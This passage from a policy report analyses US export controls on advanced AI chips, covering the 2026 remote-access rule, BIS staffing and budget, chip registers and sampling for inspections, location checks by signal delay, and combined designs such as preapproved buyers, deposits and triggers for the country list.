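TMTPost expects the costs to fall mainly on cloud companies in third countries. They will have to screen customers, keep records and possibly separate their clusters, and they may use less of their capacity if they turn away Chinese tenants. Large providers with compliance staff can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. The article also argues that the United States can change the market without seizing any servers, by making Chinese customers risky enough that providers refuse them.

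A provider that rents 500 H100s to a Shanghai retailer is well under the threshold and possibly exempt too, but it may still decide that the customer isn't worth the legal work. Critics of standards warn about this kind of overcaution, although here some of it serves BIS's purpose.

James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told Chan that the rule would cut off a huge portion of Chinese firms' access to computing power. TMTPost is more cautious, saying the effect depends on how readily BIS grants licenses and how strictly it counts linked sites, neither of which anyone has seen in practice. Tencent's Lau and other industry leaders in China expect the restrictions to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips in the long run.

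### Beijing's objections and the bill in Congress

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

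These objections could affect how long section 744.24 lasts, because the administration could suspend it in trade talks, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. According to the ABC News story, President Trump suggested on the day the rule came out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

BIS may also be less committed than usual to a rule it did not write. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

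A law would be harder to trade away. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler of New York, wants to extend export controls to remote access. BIS would then no longer need a delivery or a change of use to act, and it might be able to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips that never leave the United States.

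The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. Three days after the House vote, BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 sales and the growing interest in restricting cloud access as mixed signals about U.S. goals.

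BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster has urged companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The deadline for existing providers comes four weeks later, so some may have to apply, or drop their Chinese customers, before BIS responds to the comments.

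## Can governments verify where chips are and who uses them?

A rule based on a country list depends on the delivery address, which shows only where a server went first. If BIS licenses a shipment to Johor, the license works only while the servers stay there. A rule that tests the buyer depends on more facts, including who owns the company, whom it rents to and, since November 2026, how much computing power its Chinese tenants can use. Buyers and sellers supply most of these facts themselves. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 assumed that someone could check end users after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provided no way to do either.

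### BIS's inspectors and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does some of the checking itself through end-use checks, in which an official finds out whether a foreign buyer is genuine or still has the goods. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 such checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. The number covers everything BIS controls, not just chips.

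Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of those checks, or some 1,600. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that held all year, each did about 135 checks, or more than two a week, which leaves little time for counting servers in a large data center. According to the text of a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none.

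The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the 2026 budget at $235 million. Most of the increase would go to enforcement. In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

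| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Most of the new enforcement staff would be agents. The 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The request also includes 38 engineers to help decide license applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Those engineers matter more now that BIS has to review sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

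Congress has not granted the money yet. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes the full $450 million, while a November 12 draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes about $414 million. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Stopgap laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, so BIS is probably starting to enforce the November rule on roughly last year's budget.

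Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS and the courts imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than the agency's 2026 budget. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software. Agents who spend their time on shell companies in Southeast Asia will bring in much less, even if they stop more smuggling.

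Staffing is a constraint as well as money. The US Government Accountability Office found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% and a drop of about 25% in licenses processed.

### Why inspectors need a register

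An inspector in a Johor data center can read the serial numbers on the servers, but needs a list of the ones that should be there to know whether any are missing. BIS has license applications and export filings, but those record shipments over time, not what a site holds today. Avellar and Grunewald note that existing recordkeeping rules don't cover inventory logs. The exception is a program for data centers that BIS approves in advance, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

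*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, proposed a register of controlled chips. Sellers would report every controlled chip to BIS under the unique ID it gets in manufacturing, along with resales and any chips destroyed or lost. BIS would then pick chips at random and check that each one's registered owner still had it.

Avellar and Grunewald want a similar register, which BIS could also use to compare reports from different companies and look for contradictions. They doubt that it could cover every resale abroad, because BIS would need the cooperation of foreign resellers and governments. But even an incomplete register would help. If a Singapore reseller passed on a server without reporting it, the reseller would still be the registered owner and would have to explain where the server was.

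### How many chips to check

With a register, BIS could learn a lot from a fairly small sample. Suppose a share f of the registered chips is missing. A random check finds a chip in its proper place with probability 1 − f, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the chips are missing, 2,300 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of finding none is 0.999^2,300, or about 10%. More generally, if a fraction f of the chips is missing, a 90% chance of finding one requires about 2.3 ÷ f checks. The size of the register hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The table assumes, for illustration, that the register lists 10 million chips abroad.

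| Chips missing | Share of the register | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 2.8% | 82 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 4,600 | 0.046% | 5,000 |

The top row uses Epoch AI's central estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025. Fewer than 100 honest checks would probably have exposed that much smuggling. The bottom row is close to the proposal by Schneider and colleagues, who estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. They expected this to cost less than $5 million a year, or $1,000 per inspection. That seems low if an officer has to fly out for each one, but they expected inspectors to use the maintenance networks that chip companies already have.

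BIS can also send inspectors where it expects trouble. About 37% of the chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported are unaccounted for, so checking five picked at random from a complete list of its chips would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

The formula assumes that only smuggled chips are missing, but chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. If owners didn't report such replacements, 2,300 random checks would find about ten chips missing because they had broken for every two or three that had been smuggled. Schneider and colleagues therefore had good reason to require reports of destroyed and lost chips.

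The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognizes a missing chip. If replicas or false labels fool the inspector half the time, BIS needs twice as many checks for the same confidence.

### Papers, site visits and cameras

Avellar and Grunewald rate how hard it would be to evade ten checks that they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. The ratings are based on their judgment, not field tests.

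| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Little |
| Site visit | High | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mainly for setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate |
| Return of a random chip | High | Moderate |
| Location by signal delay | High | Little |
| Research on the buyer's owners | Medium | Little |
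| Audit of a seller's customer checks | Medium | Little |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Little |
| Audit of a cloud provider | Medium | Moderate |

An auditor can trace documents by taking a random sample of chips and comparing their licenses, invoices, purchase orders and end-use statements. The auditor then checks the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts to see whether the right number of chips arrived. Auditors could use language models to read most of the paperwork, which would keep the cost down. This method can expose documents that contradict one another, but it can't detect false documents that are consistent.

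Before a site visit, the company sends its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, take photographs tagged with the time and location, and file a report. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet and to make sure the machines work, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas. Each modern AI chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that, unlike a sticker, can prove the chip's identity when it is switched on. Because site visits take so much labor, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports.

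Inspectors can also miss chips at sites they don't visit. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to judge each state on a wide range of information. Chip inspectors who visit only the data centers on a company's own list could make a similar mistake, so it helps to compare that list with import records and electricity use. Ansari notes that power consumption can reveal large clusters of chips, although on its own it can't distinguish AI training from other uses such as climate simulation.

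Inspecting a data center by video is cheaper than traveling to it. The data center can install fixed cameras, as nuclear sites do for the IAEA, or its staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them over a live link. Both methods can show that servers are present, but their main weakness is that a company can stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack, and by using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage.

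BIS could also have owners send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to the chips. It would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office by an established courier. Staff there would examine it and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Data centers already swap out broken chips, so the extra work would be small, and BIS could lend a replacement. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a relabeled or fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

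### Finding a chip by its signal delay

A chip can also report its own location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a short message, and the chip signs its reply with its cryptographic key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

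If the landmark is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers, an area that includes Johor but not China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a genuine reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. But a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a Johor data center with a slow connection. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at proving that it has moved.

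Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software for the chips would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. The method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips must be running and connected to a network. Determined opponents could also interfere with the network or the landmark servers to make a chip appear to be elsewhere. More landmarks near risky locations and a register of where each chip belongs would make this harder.

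In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former BIS agent named Dunlap predicts that location reporting would produce many false positives, each of which BIS would have to investigate. He calls paperwork and end-use checks more realistic. As a hypothetical example, if a million chips reported their location and 0.5% of them wrongly appeared out of place during a year, there would be 5,000 cases to investigate, nearly three times the number of end-use checks BIS did in 2025 for all goods. Automated follow-up messages could settle some of these cases, but a system with too many false alarms would use up the staff time it was supposed to save.

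Nvidia is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the software as opt-in, so a smuggler can leave it off, but it could still help an honest data center prove that its chips are in place. If sellers made it a condition of sale, a customer's refusal to turn it on would be a warning sign.

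### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make such checks compulsory. It was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at enactment.

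That wording doesn't necessarily mean tracking, since the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options Commerce can choose from. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, the act would add little to the certificates that front companies already sign. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that a smuggler could prepare for the bill's "periodic" inspections, and says they should be random or at very short notice. The sampling formula supports this, since it works only if the owner can't predict which chip an inspector will choose.

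In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has a stake in the bill, but his account fits with Nvidia's ongoing work to build the technology.

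Foreign customers may not accept location verification even if it is technically feasible. It adds software that communicates with outside servers, which gives attackers another target. Owners may also not want Nvidia or the American government to know where their machines are. Estimating a chip's location from network delay requires only the chip's identity and reply time, not the customer's data, but customers have to trust that the software does nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears of hidden tracking or shutdown features in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. If buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf came to share these fears, some might prefer chips without location verification, including Chinese ones.

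In July 2026 supporters moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a December 3 Politico report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a group of chip bills for the package. Negotiators had been expected to release the final text in December.

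### Checking owners and tenants

Location checks can't identify a hidden owner or a remote user. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers collect the buyer's registration number, shareholders and their stakes, directors, and the address where the chips will run. The seller would then check the names against the Entity List and other US government lists, and use a commercial service to search corporate filings for hidden connections. This can expose a Chinese parent behind several layers of companies. The search depends on the quality of the service's data, and these checks don't catch changes after the sale.

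Sellers may skip these checks or do them badly, so accredited auditors could review them. BIS would compare the auditors' reports with licenses and shipment records and look for large customers that no report covers. Without that comparison, a seller could avoid scrutiny by not mentioning a customer.

An auditor could also check whether a buyer's stated use for the chips matches the business shown in its registration and accounts. This check would probably have caught Janford Realtor, the Tampa property company, but would probably miss a front company that calls itself a cloud provider.

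For rented chips, the useful records belong to the cloud provider, which already collects them for billing. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider report each customer's use twice a year in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × share of the peak in use × seconds × number of chips

Section 744.24 limits the capacity a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license, but not the total computing it does for them. Running at half their peak speed, 757 H100s, the most that fit under the limit, would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in a year. The yearly total exceeds the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". An audit of total use would therefore let BIS detect accumulated computing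 that the November threshold misses.

These audits could also miss a customer who splits work between providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. But customer lists are commercially sensitive, and a provider outside the United States might refuse to share them.

It is harder to tell whether a tenant is training a model or doing exempt work such as recommending products. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work, and they are meant to distinguish training from other computing, not one commercial use of AI from another.

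### What host governments do

Unlike BIS officers abroad, Malaysian and Singaporean officials can search a shipment at the border, demand a local company's records and arrest its directors.

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit to export, transship or carry in transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule uses a part of Malaysia's strategic trade law that can cover goods outside its ordinary control list. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Like the November 2026 rule, it combines a fixed requirement with one that depends on judgment. Smugglers can avoid the permit by declaring the chips as something else, as the shipper at Kuala Lumpur's airport apparently did in June 2026, so customs officers have to open some shipments to check their contents.

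After the United States added Malaysia to its license requirement, the Malaysian government began to look at earlier shipments too. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that local authorities will determine whether companies re-exported chips that entered or passed through the country, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law. Because Malaysia has its own import and export records, the review could show whether chips were re-exported, which American investigators have struggled to establish. It will find little if exporters misdescribed their goods or if officials don't know which importers to examine, and Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names.

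Singapore says it doesn't have to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to respect them and acts against deception. Its customs service checks declarations and permits under Singapore's own law on strategic goods. In the server cases, prosecutors have relied on fraud and money laundering charges.

Fraud charges require that someone deceived the seller. If a reseller knows where the servers are going and sells them anyway, prosecutors would need a different charge. But American rules give suppliers a reason to ask every buyer who the end user will be, and a buyer who lies may commit a crime in Singapore even though Singapore has no such export rule.

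## Which designs combine country lists with tests of the buyer?

BIS already combines country lists with tests of the buyer. A server bound for Malaysia needs a license because of its destination, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the seller reports the sale. Other combinations go further and differ mainly in who must establish the facts about a buyer.

### Buyers approved in advance

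For years BIS has kept a list of "validated end users" in China and India, companies that can receive certain goods without a new license each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers. A data center can qualify only in a country where advanced chips need a license, and never in a D:5 country. The country list therefore limits which data centers have a reason to apply, and BIS vets those that do. Exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses, so data centers there should in principle be able to apply.

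The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State judge each application. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* lists what they can ask for, including current and likely customers, any dealings with companies on US restricted lists, and plans for physical and computer security. The host government must also give assurances about how the technology will be used.

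An approved operator receives a letter of conditions, which may require it to admit American inspectors, bar certain people, and keep the computing power it supplies to countries of concern below a threshold. These conditions let BIS limit Chinese rentals at approved sites two years before it wrote section 744.24 for everyone else. Twice a year, the operator reports its inventory, its customers and what they use the chips for. It can move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* requires separate permission to send them abroad.

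The committee's voting rules favor caution. Under the regulations, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one. For the Entity List, adding a company takes a majority and removing one takes a unanimous vote.

There is little public sign that data centers have used the program. Its terms kept changing, so a company had little reason to spend months on an application. Three months after the program opened, the Diffusion Rule created two new kinds of approval, "universal" and "national". BIS never enforced that rule, but the vetting guidelines for both kinds were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule three months later.

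The main objection is that only large operators can afford the process, so preapproval protects them from smaller competitors. Some customers may also refuse to have their names sent to Washington. But smaller operators can still apply for ordinary licenses, and the larger ones give BIS signed inventories of their chips. Under this program, Megaspeed would have had to report its missing chips within months or sign a false inventory, which would have given prosecutors a specific statement to disprove.

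### Agreements with governments

The United States has also negotiated directly with governments that want large numbers of chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion, as the two countries announced plans for a huge AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. The approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

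Each allocation equals more than 77,000 H100s, even at a TPP of 35,000 per chip, which is low for this model. The Diffusion Rule would have licensed about 50,000 H100s for an entire middle country over three years.

G42 had already made concessions to get American technology. It used Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, but its chief executive said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, backed by an assurance agreement involving the US and UAE governments. An ownership test would not have required any of this, because G42 was never a Chinese company.

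A host government can do things that BIS can't, such as search a warehouse without the owner's consent. But it also wants the investment, so it may not look hard for violations that could end it. The Emirates are one of the four main hubs through which battlefield goods reach Russia, so an Emirati promise to stop diversion needs checking. Supporters can reply that a few large data centers are much easier to watch than thousands of small traders, and that the United States can stop the next delivery if something goes wrong. That threat depends on the American government being willing to carry it out, and an administration that has announced a deal as a diplomatic success might not want to find a violation.

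### A presumption that the buyer must rebut

BIS can also presume that export restrictions apply in risky cases unless the companies involved prove otherwise. It has done this since January 2025 for factories that make chips designed by other companies.

A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 might design its own chip and order it from TSMC through a front company that misstates what the chip can do. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the control thresholds. It adds that a contract might forbid the factory to examine the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

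BIS therefore switched to facts that the manufacturers can check themselves. It presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometers or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip meant for data centers. The factory or packaging company then needs whatever license such a chip requires, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. **The designer is trusted.** BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Others could count as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent in D:5 or Macau, and gave the factory information to report to BIS.
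2. **The factory packages the chip itself,** outside D:5 and Macau, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.** BIS initially approved 24 of them.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The estimate for each piece of silicon, called a die, is simple:

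approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × area in square millimeters

At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die has about 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. A package with two of these dies has about 50 billion, which is over it. For comparison, an H100 has about 80 billion. BIS counts the transistors in the whole package, so a designer can't get under the limit by splitting a powerful chip into two modest ones.

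BIS tightened the first route in April 2026. Since then, a designer that isn't yet approved can count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

The November 2026 rule then narrowed the other two routes for some designers. According to ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, the attestations no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in D:1, D:4, D:5 or one of the five newly listed countries, so these designers have only the trusted-designer route. A chip design firm in Singapore, for example, now generally needs BIS's approval even if its chip is small and TSMC packages it.

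This change adds a country list to a presumption, and it has the usual drawback. ETNews reports that smaller design firms were the main users of the attestations, and Korean factories and packagers may lose their orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have kept the routes open and relied on the transistor count, which doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. BIS said the change would give the government oversight of firms in those countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. It is unclear whether the attestations were failing or BIS was being careful.

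The same idea could apply to finished servers. BIS could presume that a new reseller in Malaysia will divert a large order unless it shows where the machines will run and that the building has enough power. In the earlier invented example, a presumption based on electrical capacity would stop 60 of the 100 fronts and 57 honest buyers. The other 40 fronts would still get through, and most of the honest buyers who were stopped might later prove themselves another way.

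The presumption works better for factories than for server sellers. A few factories make all the advanced chips, and a chip's transistor count doesn't change after packaging. But a server can be moved from Johor to Shenzhen within a month of the buyer rebutting the presumption.

### Sellers and buyers with more to lose

Under current law, the original seller is liable for a resale only if it knew of the diversion. Congress could make sellers liable further down the resale chain, for example by charging Nvidia or a server builder a fixed amount for each of its chips found in China, no matter who resold it.

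Suppose a server builder earns 10 on a server worth 100 and is charged 50 for each one found in China. Selling through a reseller stops being profitable if the builder expects investigators to find more than 20% of that reseller's servers there. Nvidia earns far more on each chip, so changing its behavior would take a larger charge. The charge would also punish a careful company that a smuggler fooled, and careful companies might respond by refusing every small reseller. Congress could reduce the unfairness by exempting sellers whose customers had passed an independent audit.

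**Private auditors.** Avellar and Grunewald note that no system exists for accrediting export auditors, and cite a separate proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to create one. BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to non-public export filings. An auditor could then see that a company ordering 500 servers from Dell had also ordered 500 from Super Micro.

Auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they inspect hire and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In the experimental group, plants did not choose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant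 met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than hidden customers are to find, but the study suggests that BIS should choose the auditors instead of letting sellers do it.

A buyer could pay a deposit on each server and get the money back, perhaps in stages over several years, after inspectors confirmed the server's location. European customs officials require a similar guarantee for goods in transit, which covers the unpaid duty until the goods arrive.

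A smuggler makes 50 to 100, before expenses, on servers worth 100. If fakes would fool the inspectors half the time, the deposit has to exceed 100 to wipe out the lower profit and 200 to wipe out the higher one:

deposit × chance of losing it > profit from smuggling

An honest buyer would get the whole deposit back, but at an interest rate of 8%, tying up a deposit equal to the price of the servers would cost 8% of that price each year. Many small companies couldn't afford that. A bank or insurer could guarantee the deposit for a fee instead, and would then have its own reason to check whether the data center exists. BIS may also need new authority from Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids it to charge fees for license applications, and companies could argue that a deposit counts as a fee.

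**Rewards for whistleblowers.** The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. For the $95 million Cadence penalty, the reward would have been $9.5 million to $28.5 million. Large-scale smuggling needs many helpers. Staging thousands of replica servers, as alleged in the Super Micro scheme, would have required people to move boxes and attach labels.

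A shell company may have no money to pay a fine, however, so a share of the fine would give informants no financial reason to report it. Congress could pay those informants from the fines of larger companies. BIS's overstretched enforcement staff would also have to investigate many tips, some of them from competitors and dismissed employees.

### A country list with a published trigger

BIS gave no figures for the risk of diversion when it listed Malaysia, so the Malaysian government has no target to meet to get off the list. BIS could publish a level of missing chips at which it would add a country, and a lower level at which it would remove one.

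One possible measure is:

missing share = 1 − (chips found in the country ÷ chips imported and not lawfully re-exported)

For Megaspeed alone, the missing share is about 37%. Applying a 10% trigger to the whole country would require a count of every importer's chips, which customs records can't provide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states monitor shipments and track inventories so that they reliably know where advanced chips are. The proposal is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, but the same records could supply the count.

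The closest working model is in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes the assessment results that lead it to review a country for its "grey list". It added the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country carried out an agreed plan of reforms. Countries evidently want to get off the list. The EU used trade statistics in deciding to ban certain exports to Kyrgyzstan, but it had not announced in advance what figures would lead to a ban.

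Publishing the level also lets smugglers work out how much they can move. If a country imports 200,000 chips a year, 19,000 could disappear without tripping a 10% trigger, and a network using five such countries could take 95,000. That is about a third of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. BIS could add a cap on the absolute number of missing chips and keep the Secretary's power to act earlier.

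Delay is harder to fix. If statistics arrive two months late and BIS waits for four bad months in a row, smugglers have half a year before it acts. At the 2025 rate, 140,000 chips would reach China in that time. A trigger is probably better for deciding when to remove a country from the list, since a government will work to meet a known target and a late decision does little harm.

### How the designs do against each route

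Each judgment in the table covers one control by itself and assumes that the government enforces it with about its current resources. The country list resembles November's, which leaves many countries out. The knowledge standard includes the new data center control. The judgment of preapproval assumes a country list, because without one nobody would need the approval. Judgments marked with a dagger (†) are based on argument. The others are based on a case, trade data or the wording of a rule, and many of the cases are allegations that no court has tested.

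| Control | Shell buyer abroad | US front company | Data center with missing chips | Chinese subsidiary abroad | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country list alone | Raises cost: trade moves to unlisted countries | Raises cost: must name an unlisted country† | Raises cost: licensing checks the operator first† | Raises cost: subsidiary buys elsewhere | Leaves open: renting is not an export |
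| Ownership test alone | Leaves open: buyer has local owners | Leaves open: buyer is American on paper | Leaves open: operator may have no Chinese owner | Closes if ownership is visible† | Leaves open: provider owns the chips |
| Knowledge standard alone | Raises cost: some sellers refuse | Raises cost: Thai orders failed | Raises cost: Nvidia stopped sales, but late | Leaves open: nothing is diverted | Raises cost: customers can split contracts† |
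| Preapproved buyers | Raises cost: shell would fail vetting† | Raises cost: false user would fail vetting† | Raises cost: regular inventories and inspections† | Raises cost: vetting covers owners† | Raises cost: conditions can cap Chinese use |
| Government agreements | Raises cost: local police can search† | Raises cost: host can check the named user† | Raises cost: host can demand records† | Leaves open unless the terms forbid it† | Raises cost: terms can cover tenants† |
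| Rebuttable presumption | Raises cost: must prove site and power† | Raises cost: must prove a real user† | Leaves open: a real site rebuts it† | Leaves open: a real site rebuts it† | Leaves open: chips stay where declared† |
| Liability, deposits, audits and rewards | Raises cost: deposit lost, helpers may talk† | Raises cost: sellers check the user† | Raises cost: missing chips forfeit deposits† | Leaves open: chips stay where declared† | Leaves open: no chips are missing† |
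| List with a trigger | Raises cost: next country gets listed sooner† | Raises cost: same effect on false destinations† | Raises cost: missing chips count toward the trigger† | Raises cost: only in listed countries† | Leaves open: import records match |

Only one cell is marked "closes", and that holds only if the Chinese company doesn't hide its ownership, since one that does becomes a shell buyer. Most entries for the combined designs carry a dagger because governments have barely tried them on chips. The presumption has been used for chip factories, but we can't learn much about servers from that.

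Preapproval is the only combined design that makes every route harder. The package of liability, deposits, audits and rewards doesn't address subsidiaries or rentals, but it best complements preapproval because smugglers can't avoid it by switching countries. These look like the two strongest designs, though this is a judgment about untested policies.

### Five questions for the two strongest designs

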